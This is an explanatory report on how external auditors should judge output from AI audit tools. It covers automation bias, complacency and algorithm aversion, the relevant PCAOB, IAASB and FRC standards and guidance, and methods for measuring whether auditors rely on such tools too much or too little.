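# Professional skepticism and automation bias when auditors rely on AI tools

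## What auditors do and what AI tools do for them

In an external audit, an independent accounting firm examines the financial statements that a company's management has prepared. The auditor collects evidence and issues an opinion on whether the statements give a fair picture. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot go through the company's books themselves. Audit firms now do a growing part of this work with software, some of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), so auditors increasingly have to judge a program's output. They can err by accepting it too readily or by discounting it too heavily.

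### What an audit promises

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that carry them out. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees auditors in the United Kingdom. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries use, some with local changes.

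The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is high but falls short of certainty. A misstatement is material when it is large enough to influence the people who use the statements. Hardly any investor in a company with $2 billion of profit would act differently on learning that it had overstated its travel costs by $40,000, but many might if it had overstated its revenue by $300 million.

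Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on statements that are materially misstated. Auditors aim to keep this risk low because they cannot eliminate it. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) therefore allows a firm to accept a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool if the procedure still leaves audit risk lower than the alternatives would. As a result, auditors may have to work with a tool that is useful but sometimes wrong.

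An audit starts with risk assessment, in which the team learns how the business makes its money, reads the board's minutes, looks at the company's internal controls and works out where the financial statements could be materially wrong. The team then plans procedures to address those risks. These procedures produce audit evidence, such as invoices, contracts, bank confirmations and recalculations. The PCAOB requires this evidence to be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). A bank's letter confirming a cash balance is usually better evidence than the finance director's own statement of the balance.

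A large company records far more transactions in a year than anyone could check by hand, so auditors have traditionally tested a sample, say sixty sales invoices, and drawn a conclusion about the rest. Software can run a full-population test, which covers every transaction, but the FRC cautions that the results may be less conclusive about each item than traditional testing would be. For example, an auditor who traces one sale to a signed delivery note learns more about that sale than a program that compares a million ledger lines with a pattern reveals about any one of them.

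Auditors record each procedure, its evidence and its conclusion in a workpaper. Junior staff typically write many of these, seniors and managers review them, and the engagement partner answers for the whole audit. The PCAOB requires the partner to determine that the significant judgments behind the report are appropriate and that enough good evidence supports them. Reviewers work largely from the file, so if a junior accepts a tool's wrong output and writes it up neatly, they have to go back to the evidence to find the error. Using software does not change who is accountable. When the FRC issued its AI guidance in March 2026, Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards, said that firms and responsible individuals remain accountable for audit quality, as Board Agenda reported.

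### Four kinds of output

AI tools mostly give auditors flagged exceptions, clean results, estimates or text, and each needs a different kind of checking.

An exception is an item that a tool flags for further investigation. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an imaginary firm testing a retailer's journal entries, the records that post amounts to accounts in the ledger. Auditors pay special attention to these because someone inside the company can use one to record false revenue. The firm's tool applies fixed rules that each entry passes or fails, such as whether it uses an odd pair of accounts. It also uses an AI model to rate how unusual each entry is compared with all the others. The firm decides how much weight to give the rules and the model and sets a threshold, and the team must follow up every entry above it. Exceptions that turn out not to be misstatements are false positives.

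The factsheet to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* lists current and potential uses of AI, including tools that match supporting documents to sampled transactions and tools that check the arithmetic of the financial statements. A clean result means the tool found no exceptions, so the auditor has nothing in particular to look at. The records may be right, or the test may have been unable to catch the error, since a forged invoice can match a false sale.

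Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as how many customers will default or what warranty claims will cost. An auditor can build a separate estimate and compare it with management's. The FRC says that AI systems for auditing may include components that estimate provisions, which are liabilities of uncertain timing or amount. *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) cites an older example from banking, a 2016 KPMG project to evaluate the grades that banks give their commercial loans. If the tool's figure differs from management's, the auditor has to decide how far to move toward the tool's.

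Drafted text is the newest of the four. In one of the FRC's examples, a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and generates text, summarizes a year of board minutes and picks out what an auditor might care about. The system must cite the passage behind each statement, and the auditor must still read the minutes. Training warns staff that the summaries tend to sound fluent and confident even when they are wrong. Other tools write first drafts of workpapers.

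Real products mix these kinds. The FRC also describes a tool that extracts terms from sales contracts, calculates a risk score for each contract and sends those above a threshold to the auditor for testing. Every contract below the threshold has, in effect, received a clean result.

Firms are now combining such steps into longer workflows run by agents, AI programs that carry out several tasks in a row with some autonomy. *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a framework Deloitte designed to bring its new and existing agents together. In November 2026 KPMG (2026) announced the US launch of a system in which auditors direct and review workflows that agents coordinate. KPMG has also run a pilot AI audit of a company in Britain's FTSE 250 share index, using more than 100 agents that partners, managers and junior staff had built over four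 months, according to the Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*. The firm said the technology produced better questions than its own accountants did about some parts of the client's finances, though people still had to intervene, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). KPMG was assessing its own system, and even if its assessment is right, someone still has to judge the answers.

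### One risk score, four readings

Auditing standards require auditors to exercise professional skepticism when they judge evidence. The PCAOB defines it as an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence, and the international standards use nearly the same words (Tashkovski and Zdolšek, 2026, *Auditor's Professional Judgement and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in External Auditing*). The US standard requires auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and to consider their own biases too. An auditor who critically assesses a good tool will often end up trusting it.

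Suppose a tool scores every journal entry from 0 to 100 and the firm requires follow-up on any entry above 70. One entry records $900,000 of revenue on the last day of the year and scores 12. The auditor knows that half the accounting department has left since the summer.

A skeptical auditor asks what the score of 12 measures, and pulls the contract because the score can miss risks. If it reflects how unusual an entry is compared with the rest, a type of entry that staff get wrong all year will look normal, a weakness the FRC points out in its own example. The ledger also doesn't show who has quit. *Over-reliance on automation* (2024), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), quotes an IAASB passage that gives high turnover in the accounting department as an example of what a risk tool may fail to take into account.

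Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's output even when other information shows or suggests that it is wrong. An auditor with this bias thinks about the departures and feels uneasy, but accepts the 12 anyway.

Complacency is too little monitoring. After weeks in which low-scoring entries have been fine, a complacent auditor stops looking at them, or at anything that might bear on them, and so never begins to feel uneasy.

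Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice from a computer more than identical advice from a person. It is easier to see when the score is high. For example, an auditor might accept a client's one-line explanation for an entry that scores 91, but spend an afternoon investigating if a colleague on the fraud team gave the same warning.

High scores also deserve skepticism, as an example from the FRC shows. The tool flags a group of entries because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team checks the values and finds that they are correct. Rather than dismiss the flags as false positives, the team considers that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the unusual ones. It investigates those and finds that someone recorded the description wrongly. The transactions are genuine and there is no fraud, but the team now knows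 why the tool flagged the first group.

These states of mind can be hard for an observer to tell apart. If nobody tested an entry that the tool scored 12, the reason could be automation bias, complacency, or sensible trust in a tool whose low scores are nearly always right. It could also be a misunderstanding, since the FRC warns that an auditor may take a risk tool's output for a conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform a judgment. Over-reliance means giving the tool's output more weight than its accuracy on the task warrants, under-reliance means giving it less, and calibrated reliance rises and falls with that accuracy. Judging whether an auditor relied on the tool too much or too little therefore requires knowing how accurate it is.

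### Where the ideas came from

All three biases were first described outside auditing. Automation bias and complacency come from research on people who supervise machines, such as pilots and the operators of industrial processes. Researchers usually treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the studies and proposed a single explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A junior auditor with five workpapers due on Friday is in a similar position, but can usually reopen the file the next morning, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to notice a fault.

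Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five studies, people used real data to forecast either how well MBA students had done or how US states ranked by departing airline passengers. Some participants first saw how a statistical model's forecasts compared with the true results, some saw how a person's did, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, with people making 15–29% more error on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both forecasters had seen it outperform the person.

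Participants who had not seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster, so they did not dislike machines in general. Seeing the model err lowered their confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person make larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one. The participants were recruited through a university laboratory or online and had at most $10 in bonuses at stake, so the numbers may not carry over to professionals. The effect is still worrying for auditing, because a tool that flags journal entries shows auditors its false positives all day but not the misstatements it misses. Auditors could grow averse to the tool because of the false positives and remain complacent about what it misses.

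Audit researchers have since changed the meaning of algorithm aversion slightly. Dietvorst and colleagues had compared people's choices with the forecasters' actual accuracy. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the weight people give a computer's advice with the weight they give the same advice from a person. An auditor who trusts the software less than a human specialist giving the same advice is averse by the newer definition, but might be trusting the software about the right amount and the specialist too much.

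### What each mistake costs

Over-reliance is dangerous mainly because the auditor may accept a clean result or a low risk score when the accounts contain a misstatement, and investors then get a favorable opinion on figures that are wrong. Over-reliance on a flag is usually less harmful, since the worst outcome tends to be hours spent on a harmless entry or an argument with the client over an unnecessary adjustment.

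Under-reliance wastes good evidence. If auditors discount sound output that supports the company's figures, they repeat work unnecessarily and have less time for other work. If they discount sound output that contradicts management, they may not push for a change, and management's number then stays in the accounts. Commerford and colleagues found in an experiment that auditors proposed smaller adjustments to management's complex estimates when the contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was largest where management had used relatively objective inputs.

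Suppose a bank estimates its loan losses at $50 million, but the auditor's evidence points to $62 million. If the auditor would ask for a $10 million correction when that evidence comes from a specialist, but asks for only $6 million when it comes from software, the bank reports $4 million more profit before tax. The auditor may well feel skeptical, but that skepticism is directed at the software and benefits management.

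## What skepticism requires when software selects items or flags risks

Standard-setters defined professional skepticism with management in mind. They have since extended their definitions to software, but some parts apply to it better than others.

PCAOB standard AS 1000 sets out what skepticism includes and applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. Auditors must stay neutral about management's honesty, consider their own biases, and weigh evidence that contradicts management as well as evidence that supports it. They must also stay alert to signs of error or fraud, and they should not be satisfied with evidence that is "less than persuasive." Skepticism under the standard covers "other information" as well as evidence, so auditors must critically assess even a risk score that only helps them decide where to look.

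Skepticism also requires the auditor to act. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2013), which represents US public company auditors, divides the requirements of skepticism into attributes, mindset and action. An auditor who feels uneasy about a score of 12 but does nothing meets the mindset requirement but not the action requirement.

### Doubting management and doubting a tool

The rule about honesty makes no sense for a tool, because a program has no financial stake in this year's profit. It may still be wrong for other reasons, such as developers training it on the wrong kind of company or someone loading eleven months of data instead of twelve.

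The auditors, however, do have something at stake, since the tool saves them hours and their firm has paid for it. In June 2026 the CCAB, an umbrella group for accountancy bodies in the UK and Ireland, issued a draft statement on the ethical use of AI. According to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* (2026), the draft treats relying on an AI tool to cut costs at the expense of quality as a self-interest threat, and using a system that the firm helped design as a self-review threat, because the firm is in effect reviewing its own work. Bias is therefore a bigger concern than dishonesty when auditors judge their own firm's tool.

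The IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), which is non-binding guidance, also treats checks on the client's systems separately from checks on the auditor's own tools. For a report from the client's system, it cites the requirement in ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, to obtain evidence where necessary that the information is accurate and complete. For the auditor's own tool, it cites the engagement partner's duty to use resources appropriately and the auditor's duty to design procedures that respond to the risks. This is reasonable if the firm has tested the tool before the team gets it, but it gives the individual auditor a more specific duty to check the client's report than to check the tool that reads it.

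In practice the two problems overlap, because most audit tools run on the client's data. In one of the IAASB's examples, an auditor testing lumber inventory notices that the client's system shows much higher costs than last year, but remembers from a team meeting that lumber prices have been falling. The auditor relies on the system anyway, because it is highly automated and the client had it developed specifically to track these costs. If the auditor then entered those costs into a valuation tool, the result would be wrong even if the tool itself were excellent.

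### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Researchers disagree about how much doubt an auditor should start with. Hurtt's *Development of a Scale to Measure Professional Skepticism* (2010) takes the neutral view, in which an auditor can be highly skeptical without suspecting anybody. It treats skepticism largely as a personal trait and measures it with a 30-item questionnaire covering a questioning mind, willingness to suspend judgment, search for knowledge, understanding of other people's motives, autonomy and self-esteem.

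Nelson leans toward presumptive doubt in *A Model and Literature Review of Professional Skepticism in Auditing* (2009). In Nelson's account, skeptical auditors assess a higher risk that an assertion is wrong, given the information they have, and so need more persuasive evidence before accepting it. Nelson acknowledges that too much skepticism can make an audit needlessly expensive.

The PCAOB requires auditors to be neutral about management's honesty, but it also requires them to presume some risks, such as fraud in revenue recognition. The international standards contain a similar presumption.

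The $900,000 revenue entry that scored 12 illustrates what each view implies for a tool. Suppose one such entry in 1,000 is misstated, and the tool gives a low score to 95% of correct entries and 30% of misstated ones. A low score then reduces the chance of a misstatement from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,200, and a neutral auditor might reasonably move on. But half the accounting department has left since the summer. If the auditor thinks this raises the starting chance to 1 in 50, the same low score leaves a chance of about 1 in 160, which is uncomfortably high for an entry this large. The neutral auditor would now pull the contract, because neutrality means combining the score with information the tool did not have.

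An auditor with presumptive doubt might start at 1 in 50 even if nobody had left, and would pull the contract either way. That may take an hour, which is reasonable for one entry. But the ledger might contain 40,000 low-scoring entries, and no team can pull the contract for each. An auditor who applied presumptive doubt to every low score could never use the tool to decide which entries to skip.

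Nelson's doubt concerns the assertion, in this case management's claim that the revenue is real. When the tool's score is low, doubting either that claim or the tool leads to more testing. When the score is high, doubting the claim still leads to more testing, but doubting the tool leads to less. It would therefore be better to ask auditors to be neutral about the tool and judge it on its record, and to reserve any presumption of doubt for the client's figures.

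### The rules on flagged items

Until recently, US standards had a gap on items selected by software. The PCAOB had told auditors how to plan, perform and evaluate a sample, but not what to do about items they identified while testing a whole population or a chosen part of it. An auditor could test every sale, get 3,000 exceptions and find little guidance in the standards on handling them.

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) address this gap. They change AS 1105, on audit evidence, and AS 2301, on responding to risks, and specify what auditors should consider when investigating items identified in a test of details (a test of individual items such as transactions). They apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, which means 2026 is the first year covered for calendar-year companies.

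The PCAOB kept the amendments narrow. They cover analysis of electronic information with technology-based tools, but not matters specific to AI or whether a tool is appropriate under the firm's system of quality control. The new duties on identified items apply to tests of details, but the PCAOB's research found that auditors mainly use this kind of analysis earlier, to identify and assess risks. When a tool flags an entry at that stage, auditors still rely on the general duties of skepticism and risk assessment. If they also want the procedure to count as a test, the amendments require it to achieve both purposes.

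The IAASB tried to deal with exceptions through non-binding guidance. Its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that some audit regulators objected because they feared auditors would read the guidance as permission to ignore an inordinately large number of exceptions and go back to sampling, which was more efficient. They argued that auditors cannot "unsee" what they have seen. This is reasonable, because if a program has found 3,000 odd-looking sales, a clean sample of sixty does not explain them. The auditor may well conclude that the program's criteria were poor, but has to establish that before dismissing the exceptions.

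### Automation bias in the international standards

AS 1000 mentions the auditor's potential bias without naming any particular kind. *ISA 220 (Revised)*, the IAASB's standard on managing the quality of an individual audit, is more specific. It took effect for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2022. The text, available from the Philippine Professional Regulation Commission, lists over-reliance on automated tools and techniques as a possible impediment to skepticism because the team may not critically assess the evidence. It also lists tight budgets, deadlines and pressure from management.

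The same standard names automation bias as one of six examples of unconscious bias. Another is anchoring, the tendency to hold on to an initial piece of information and inadequately assess later information against it. A risk score could trigger both if an auditor sees it before anything else in the file. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets standards for audits of US private companies. Its SAS 142 defines automation bias in nearly the same words, as Accounting Today's *Professional skepticism a critical element of the COVID-era audit* shows.

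These passages of ISA 220 are application material, which explains the requirements but does not add to them. The remedies are also only steps a team "may" take, such as warning staff where bias is more likely, bringing in more experienced people or reviewing some workpapers in more depth. An inspector would therefore find it hard to fault a team for automation bias itself, and would more likely cite a failure to obtain or evaluate evidence.

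ISA 220 is more useful on whether a firm's approval is enough reason for a team to trust a tool. Teams may ordinarily depend on the firm's policies and procedures, unless their own understanding, their practical experience or other information indicates that these will not work for the audit. Suppose a firm has approved a tool for retailers, and the team learns that its client sells mostly through franchises, which the tool was never built to handle. The team can no longer rely on the approval alone, and a partner who learns that the firm's policies or procedures are ineffective for this audit should tell the firm.

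In its 2021 guidance, the IAASB defines over-reliance as depending excessively on a tool or on a client's system. This may mean not understanding the tool, or assuming that its output is fit for use without further thought. The guidance also shows that over-reliance can begin before the tool produces any output. In its example, the auditor of a large garden center has a tool with 50 standard routines for picking out suspicious journal entries. Automation bias would mean running all 50 without thinking. One routine picks out weekend entries, which are normal for a shop that opens on weekends. None picks out revenue in December and January, when this garden center is closed. With help from a more experienced colleague, the auditor works out which routines fit and writes a new one for the closed months.

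The IAASB adds that technology may reduce some human biases, including confirmation bias, because software has no existing beliefs to defend or group to conform with. That is true of the software's calculations, but the auditor still decides which routines to run and how to interpret the results, and can be as biased as before in both decisions.

The binding standards may change, but slowly. The IAASB received extensive comments about technology on an earlier draft of ISA 500, and paused that revision to address audit evidence and responses to risk together. On August 5, 2026, the IAASB (2026) published new drafts of ISA 330 (responses to risk), ISA 500 (audit evidence) and ISA 520 (analytical procedures). The drafts strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable, and the board says they reinforce skepticism throughout the audit. It wrote principles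 rather than rules for particular technologies, reasoning that principles would hold up better as technology changes. Comments close on December 15, 2026, according to the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (2026). In its work plan, updated in March, the IAASB (2026) aims to issue final standards in the last quarter of 2027. Until then, auditors have to apply the existing standards to tools that are changing much faster.

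### Regulators' positions in 2025 and 2026

The FRC's March 2026 guidance keeps the rule that "the human auditor is always accountable." It covers faulty outputs, misused outputs and non-compliant methods. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the guidance codifies good practice and is not a response to quality deficiencies the regulator had found.

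Clear accountability gives firms a reason to test their tools, because they cannot blame the vendor for a bad audit. It is less helpful to a senior auditor who is working late and has to decide whether to accept a score of 12.

American regulators have worried more openly about how the tools may affect the people who use them. In the PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech from the fall of 2025, a board member asked how to keep a "human-in-the-loop or possibly more appropriately, a human-in-the-lead." The second phrase implies more involvement, since a person can be in the loop just by clicking "approve." The board member, who was not speaking for the whole board, warned that AI could erode auditors' critical thinking. The speech cited research in which university students who used large language models put in less mental effort and reasoned less well than students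 who used traditional search. That is a reason for concern, but the students were doing writing and research tasks and, unlike auditors, had no engagement partner reviewing their evidence and no inspector who might read the file.

The PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, made a similar point at an AICPA conference on December 9, 2025. He said AI had improved risk assessment and let auditors concentrate on areas that need judgment, but over-reliance on it might ultimately undermine their skepticism and judgment, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Acting Chair Botic Delivers Remarks at the AICPA Conference* (2025). Jim Logothetis, who was chair by September 2026, sounded more optimistic. Hood (2026) reported in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that he thinks AI will make accounting stronger, although it can do only part of an auditor's job.

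The PCAOB has not yet turned these concerns into a standard on AI. It updated its agenda in the fall of 2026 after its first public comment period on the subject, as Hagy (2026) reported in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*. The November version of the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* includes a research project on how auditors and companies use new technologies and how these may affect audit quality. The project could lead to a new standard, staff guidance or more research. A separate project on the fraud standard may also take up technology.

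The PCAOB's staff also plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by auditors and by companies in their financial reporting. The agenda does not define the term or give a date for the guidance. The term presumably means the AI tools now on the market, since the agenda lists it next to data analytics and automation as something that auditors and companies increasingly use.

The AICPA has given more guidance on everyday practice. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that it issued a practice aid in October 2026, with one section on companies' use of AI and another on auditors' use. Engagement partners should understand the tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them correctly. The AICPA plans to add more questions and answers to the auditors' section. Jennifer Burns, its chief auditor, said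 that "the auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion," which is also the FRC's position. A practice aid helps auditors apply the standards but is not itself a standard.

### More guidance, or more attention to bias?

Many in the profession want regulators to say more clearly which uses of a tool are acceptable. The PCAOB received 71 letters about its strategic priorities in 2026, and clear guidance on the practical use of technology and AI was one of their five general themes, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030*. The IAASB has also heard from people who are unsure whether even a basic term like "automated tools and techniques" includes routine calculations in Excel.

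This uncertainty can lead auditors to rely too little on AI tools. Smaller firms tend to buy or license more of their tools, and vendors often withhold details of how a tool works to protect their intellectual property. The IAASB understands that leaders of smaller firms are reluctant to acquire such tools because they want to avoid regulatory scrutiny. These firms' clients may then get a weaker audit because nobody has said how much checking is enough. Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at the ICAEW, complains in the ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that the FRC's guidance often refers to firms with teams of technology and methodology specialists, which smaller firms do not have.

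In the same article, Daniel Clark, who chairs the ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, is disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph, on Page 35" of the guidance, and thinks it got tiny coverage compared with process and compliance. Clark argues that because AI tools present wrong answers with great confidence, auditors need equal confidence to challenge them. The FRC could reply that it wrote mainly for the people who manage these systems at firms, not for the staff who use them. But it also relies on training and staff guidance to prevent misuse, and whoever designs that training would need to know a good deal about automation bias.

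Barr-Pulliam et al., a group of academics, had pressed the IAASB on the same point in response to the earlier draft of ISA 500. They asked the board to consider cognitive biases associated with technological tools and to acknowledge threats to skepticism that the draft left out, including overconfidence and outcome bias. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, could matter a great deal with false positives. A junior who spends two days on a flag that proves harmless may have been right to investigate, but a manager watching the budget may disagree, and the junior may look less hard next time.

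Regulators could meet both demands, but meeting the first carelessly would make the second more pressing. A published list of acceptable tools, for example, would give firms their answer, but it would also give a tired auditor an official reason not to question the output. Guidance on what a tool can and cannot establish would be safer, because an auditor who knows that a score measures only how unusual an item is has something specific to think about.

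Both sides have also paid little attention to the opposite error, which is relying too little on a sound tool. Algorithm aversion is not among the six biases in ISA 220, although auditors who discount a sound tool can also let management's errors through. Regulators may have good reason to worry more about over-reliance, but an auditor who read only their statements could easily conclude that distrusting the software is always safer.

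### What the auditor must be able to show

Auditors already have to defend their use of a tool to reviewers and inspectors, whatever happens with the new drafts and guidance. In its 2025 catalog, the IAASB reports that inspections repeatedly find that auditors do not consistently consider whether a procedure's input data are relevant and reliable, whether the procedure operates as designed, or whether its output serves the purpose they are using it for.

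An auditor first has to show why the tool suited the task. If the firm has approved the tool, the firm should provide much of that explanation, but the team still has to explain why the approved purpose matches this client and this risk. The IAASB's 2021 guidance gives the example of a firm that has stricter rules for tools it has not approved. The team must fill in a form documenting how it decided that the tool was fit for purpose, whether team members were competent to use it and whether it was carrying out the intended task. An auditor at the firm borrows a spreadsheet macro from another team to value intangible assets and, while filling in the form, realizes that nobody on the team properly understands how the macro calculates a value.

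Nobody can fully explain the logic of some AI tools. As part of its evidence project, the IAASB has asked whether auditors must always understand a tool's logic or whether evaluating the usefulness of its output may sometimes be enough. An auditor who cannot explain the logic will need stronger evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of how often the tool missed known errors at similar companies.

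The auditor should also be able to show that the tool received the whole ledger and that the settings were right, and should have a record of what happened to the items it flagged. The IAASB has not settled how much of this belongs in the audit file. Auditors have asked whether they must keep the input data, and whether they must document every refinement of a tool's settings or only the final version. The second question bears directly on skepticism because, if an auditor raised the threshold from 70 to 80 and then to 90 until the number of exceptions was manageable, a file containing only the final setting would omit the most important judgment in the test.

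Finally, the auditor has to explain why the conclusion follows. The international documentation standard, ISA 230, requires a file that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand. For the $900,000 entry, "the tool scored it 12, no further work" would not be enough. A better workpaper would record that the score measures how unusual an entry is and does not reflect the staff departures, so the team traced the sale to the signed contract and proof of delivery before year-end. If the team had decided not to test the entry, it would need to explain in the workpaper why a low score was good enough evidence despite the departures.

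## Measuring whether an auditor relies too much or too little

An auditor who accepts a low risk score may be biased, complacent or right. To tell which, an observer needs to know what the auditor did with the output, whether the output was correct and, ideally, what the auditor would have concluded without it. Most methods of studying reliance leave out at least one of these facts.

### Accepting and rejecting

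In the simplest case the tool is either right or wrong, and the auditor either accepts its output or rejects it. Suppose a tool rates 100 sales contracts as needing further work or not, and is right about 90 of them. One auditor handles the ratings like this:

| | Auditor accepts | Auditor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right (90)** | 84: correct acceptance | 6: under-reliance |
| **Tool is wrong (10)** | 8: over-reliance | 2: correct rejection |

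The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the auditor accepts, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the auditor rejects, here 6 of 90, or about 7%. The auditor agreed with the tool on 92 contracts, but that figure alone isn't enough to calculate either rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so researchers, like regulators, seem to worry mostly about over-reliance.

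The over-reliance rate of 80% suggests that this auditor should trust the tool less, but the auditor's overall accuracy suggests the opposite. The auditor was right about 86 contracts and would have been right about 90 by accepting all of the tool's answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same contradiction in earlier experiments. People working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more, but most of their losses came from following it when it was wrong.

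Their solution is to measure separately how often people follow the AI and how well they choose when to follow it. The auditor in the example rejected 8 ratings, close to the 10 that were wrong, but most of the rejected ratings were correct. If the contracts contained enough evidence to identify the tool's mistakes, an auditor could have rejected 8 wrong ratings and been right about 98 contracts. Telling this auditor to be generally more skeptical might only lead them to reject more correct ratings.

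Guo and colleagues also measure losses by the consequences of each error. If the auditor's two correct rejections each caught a large misstatement, their benefit could easily outweigh the time wasted on the other six.

The labels in the table can be unfair to an auditor in any single case. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and nothing in the file suggests a problem, an auditor who accepts its output has given it about the right weight, even if the output turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, which is fairer than comparing them with someone who knows the answer.

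### The auditor's first opinion

An auditor who agrees with a tool may not have relied on it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people for a decision before they see the advice and again afterward. They then count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ.

Suppose a senior auditor rates 40 contracts before seeing the tool's ratings. The senior is wrong and the tool is right on 10 of them, and the senior switches to the tool's rating on 7 of those. Schemmer and colleagues call this share, 0.7, relative AI reliance. On another 5 contracts, the senior is right and the tool is wrong, and the senior keeps the original rating on 2, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0.4. The senior therefore gave up three correct ratings for the tool's wrong ones, which the simpler table could not have shown.

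*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) likewise leaves out cases without an initial disagreement, because they do not clearly signal reliance. This is sensible for flagged items and estimates, but it is a serious limitation when the tool flags nothing. Auditors do not form a first opinion on each of a million ledger lines, so there is no initial disagreement to measure. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not alert them. Before-and-after designs suit errors of commission much better than errors of omission.

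Asking auditors for a first opinion may also change their behavior, because they have to read a contract before they can rate it. At work, they may well see the AI's score before forming an opinion. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used designs with two or more steps, so most of this research may describe people who were paying more attention than usual.

To study omission, a researcher could place a warning sign elsewhere in the file, such as the departure of half the accounting department, and record whether auditors open the contract behind a low-scoring entry. This measures what auditors look at and doesn't require them to state an opinion first.

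### How far an estimate moves

With estimates, an auditor can go part of the way toward the tool's figure. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it in full. Suppose an auditor first estimates a warranty provision at $10 million, the firm's AI tool suggests $14 million, and the auditor settles on $11 million. The weight is (11 − 10) ÷ (14 − 10), or 0.25. Another auditor also starts at $10 million, gets the same $14 million suggestion from a human specialist, and settles on $12.5 million, which gives a weight of 0.625.

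If researchers randomly assign enough auditors to the two sources and the averages differ by this much, the source caused the difference. But 0.25 is not necessarily too low, because 0.625 might be too high. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think them less able from people who simply dislike choosing them. The first group could be right about the algorithm they avoid.

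The right weight depends on how accurate the auditor and the tool are. Suppose both are unbiased, their errors are independent, and the standard deviation of the errors (roughly their typical size) is $2 million for the auditor and $1 million for the tool. If the auditor gives the tool a weight of *w*, the variance (standard deviation squared) of the final error is (1 − *w*)² × 4 + *w*² × 1. This is smallest when *w* = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the auditor should settle on $13.2 million.

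| Weight on the tool | Final estimate | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $2.00 million |
| 0.25 | $11 million | $1.52 million |
| 0.625 | $12.5 million | $0.98 million |
| 0.8 | $13.2 million | $0.89 million |
| 1 | $14 million | $1.00 million |

By this benchmark, a weight of 0.25 on the tool's figure is far too low. A weight of 0.625 is also too low if the specialist is as accurate as the tool, but the loss in accuracy is very small. The auditor would be more accurate copying the tool's figure than giving it a weight of 0.25.

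The best weight depends on how accurate the tool is and whether its errors are independent of the auditor's. If the tool's errors had a standard deviation of $3 million, the best weight would be 4 ÷ (4 + 9), or about 0.31, and the auditor who looked averse to the algorithm would have weighted it nearly correctly. If the auditor and the more accurate tool share some data, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the tool rises from 0.8 to 1, because the auditor's estimate then adds only noise to the tool's information. If both start from management's optimistic sales forecast, both estimates will be too optimistic, and no weighting can fix that.

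Firms could estimate these accuracies for warranty claims or loan defaults, since they eventually learn what the claims or defaults cost. Estimating them is much harder for a patent that the company never sells. For many of the estimates that auditors argue about most, researchers may be able to show that auditors discount a tool's estimate more than a person's, but not that they discount it too much.

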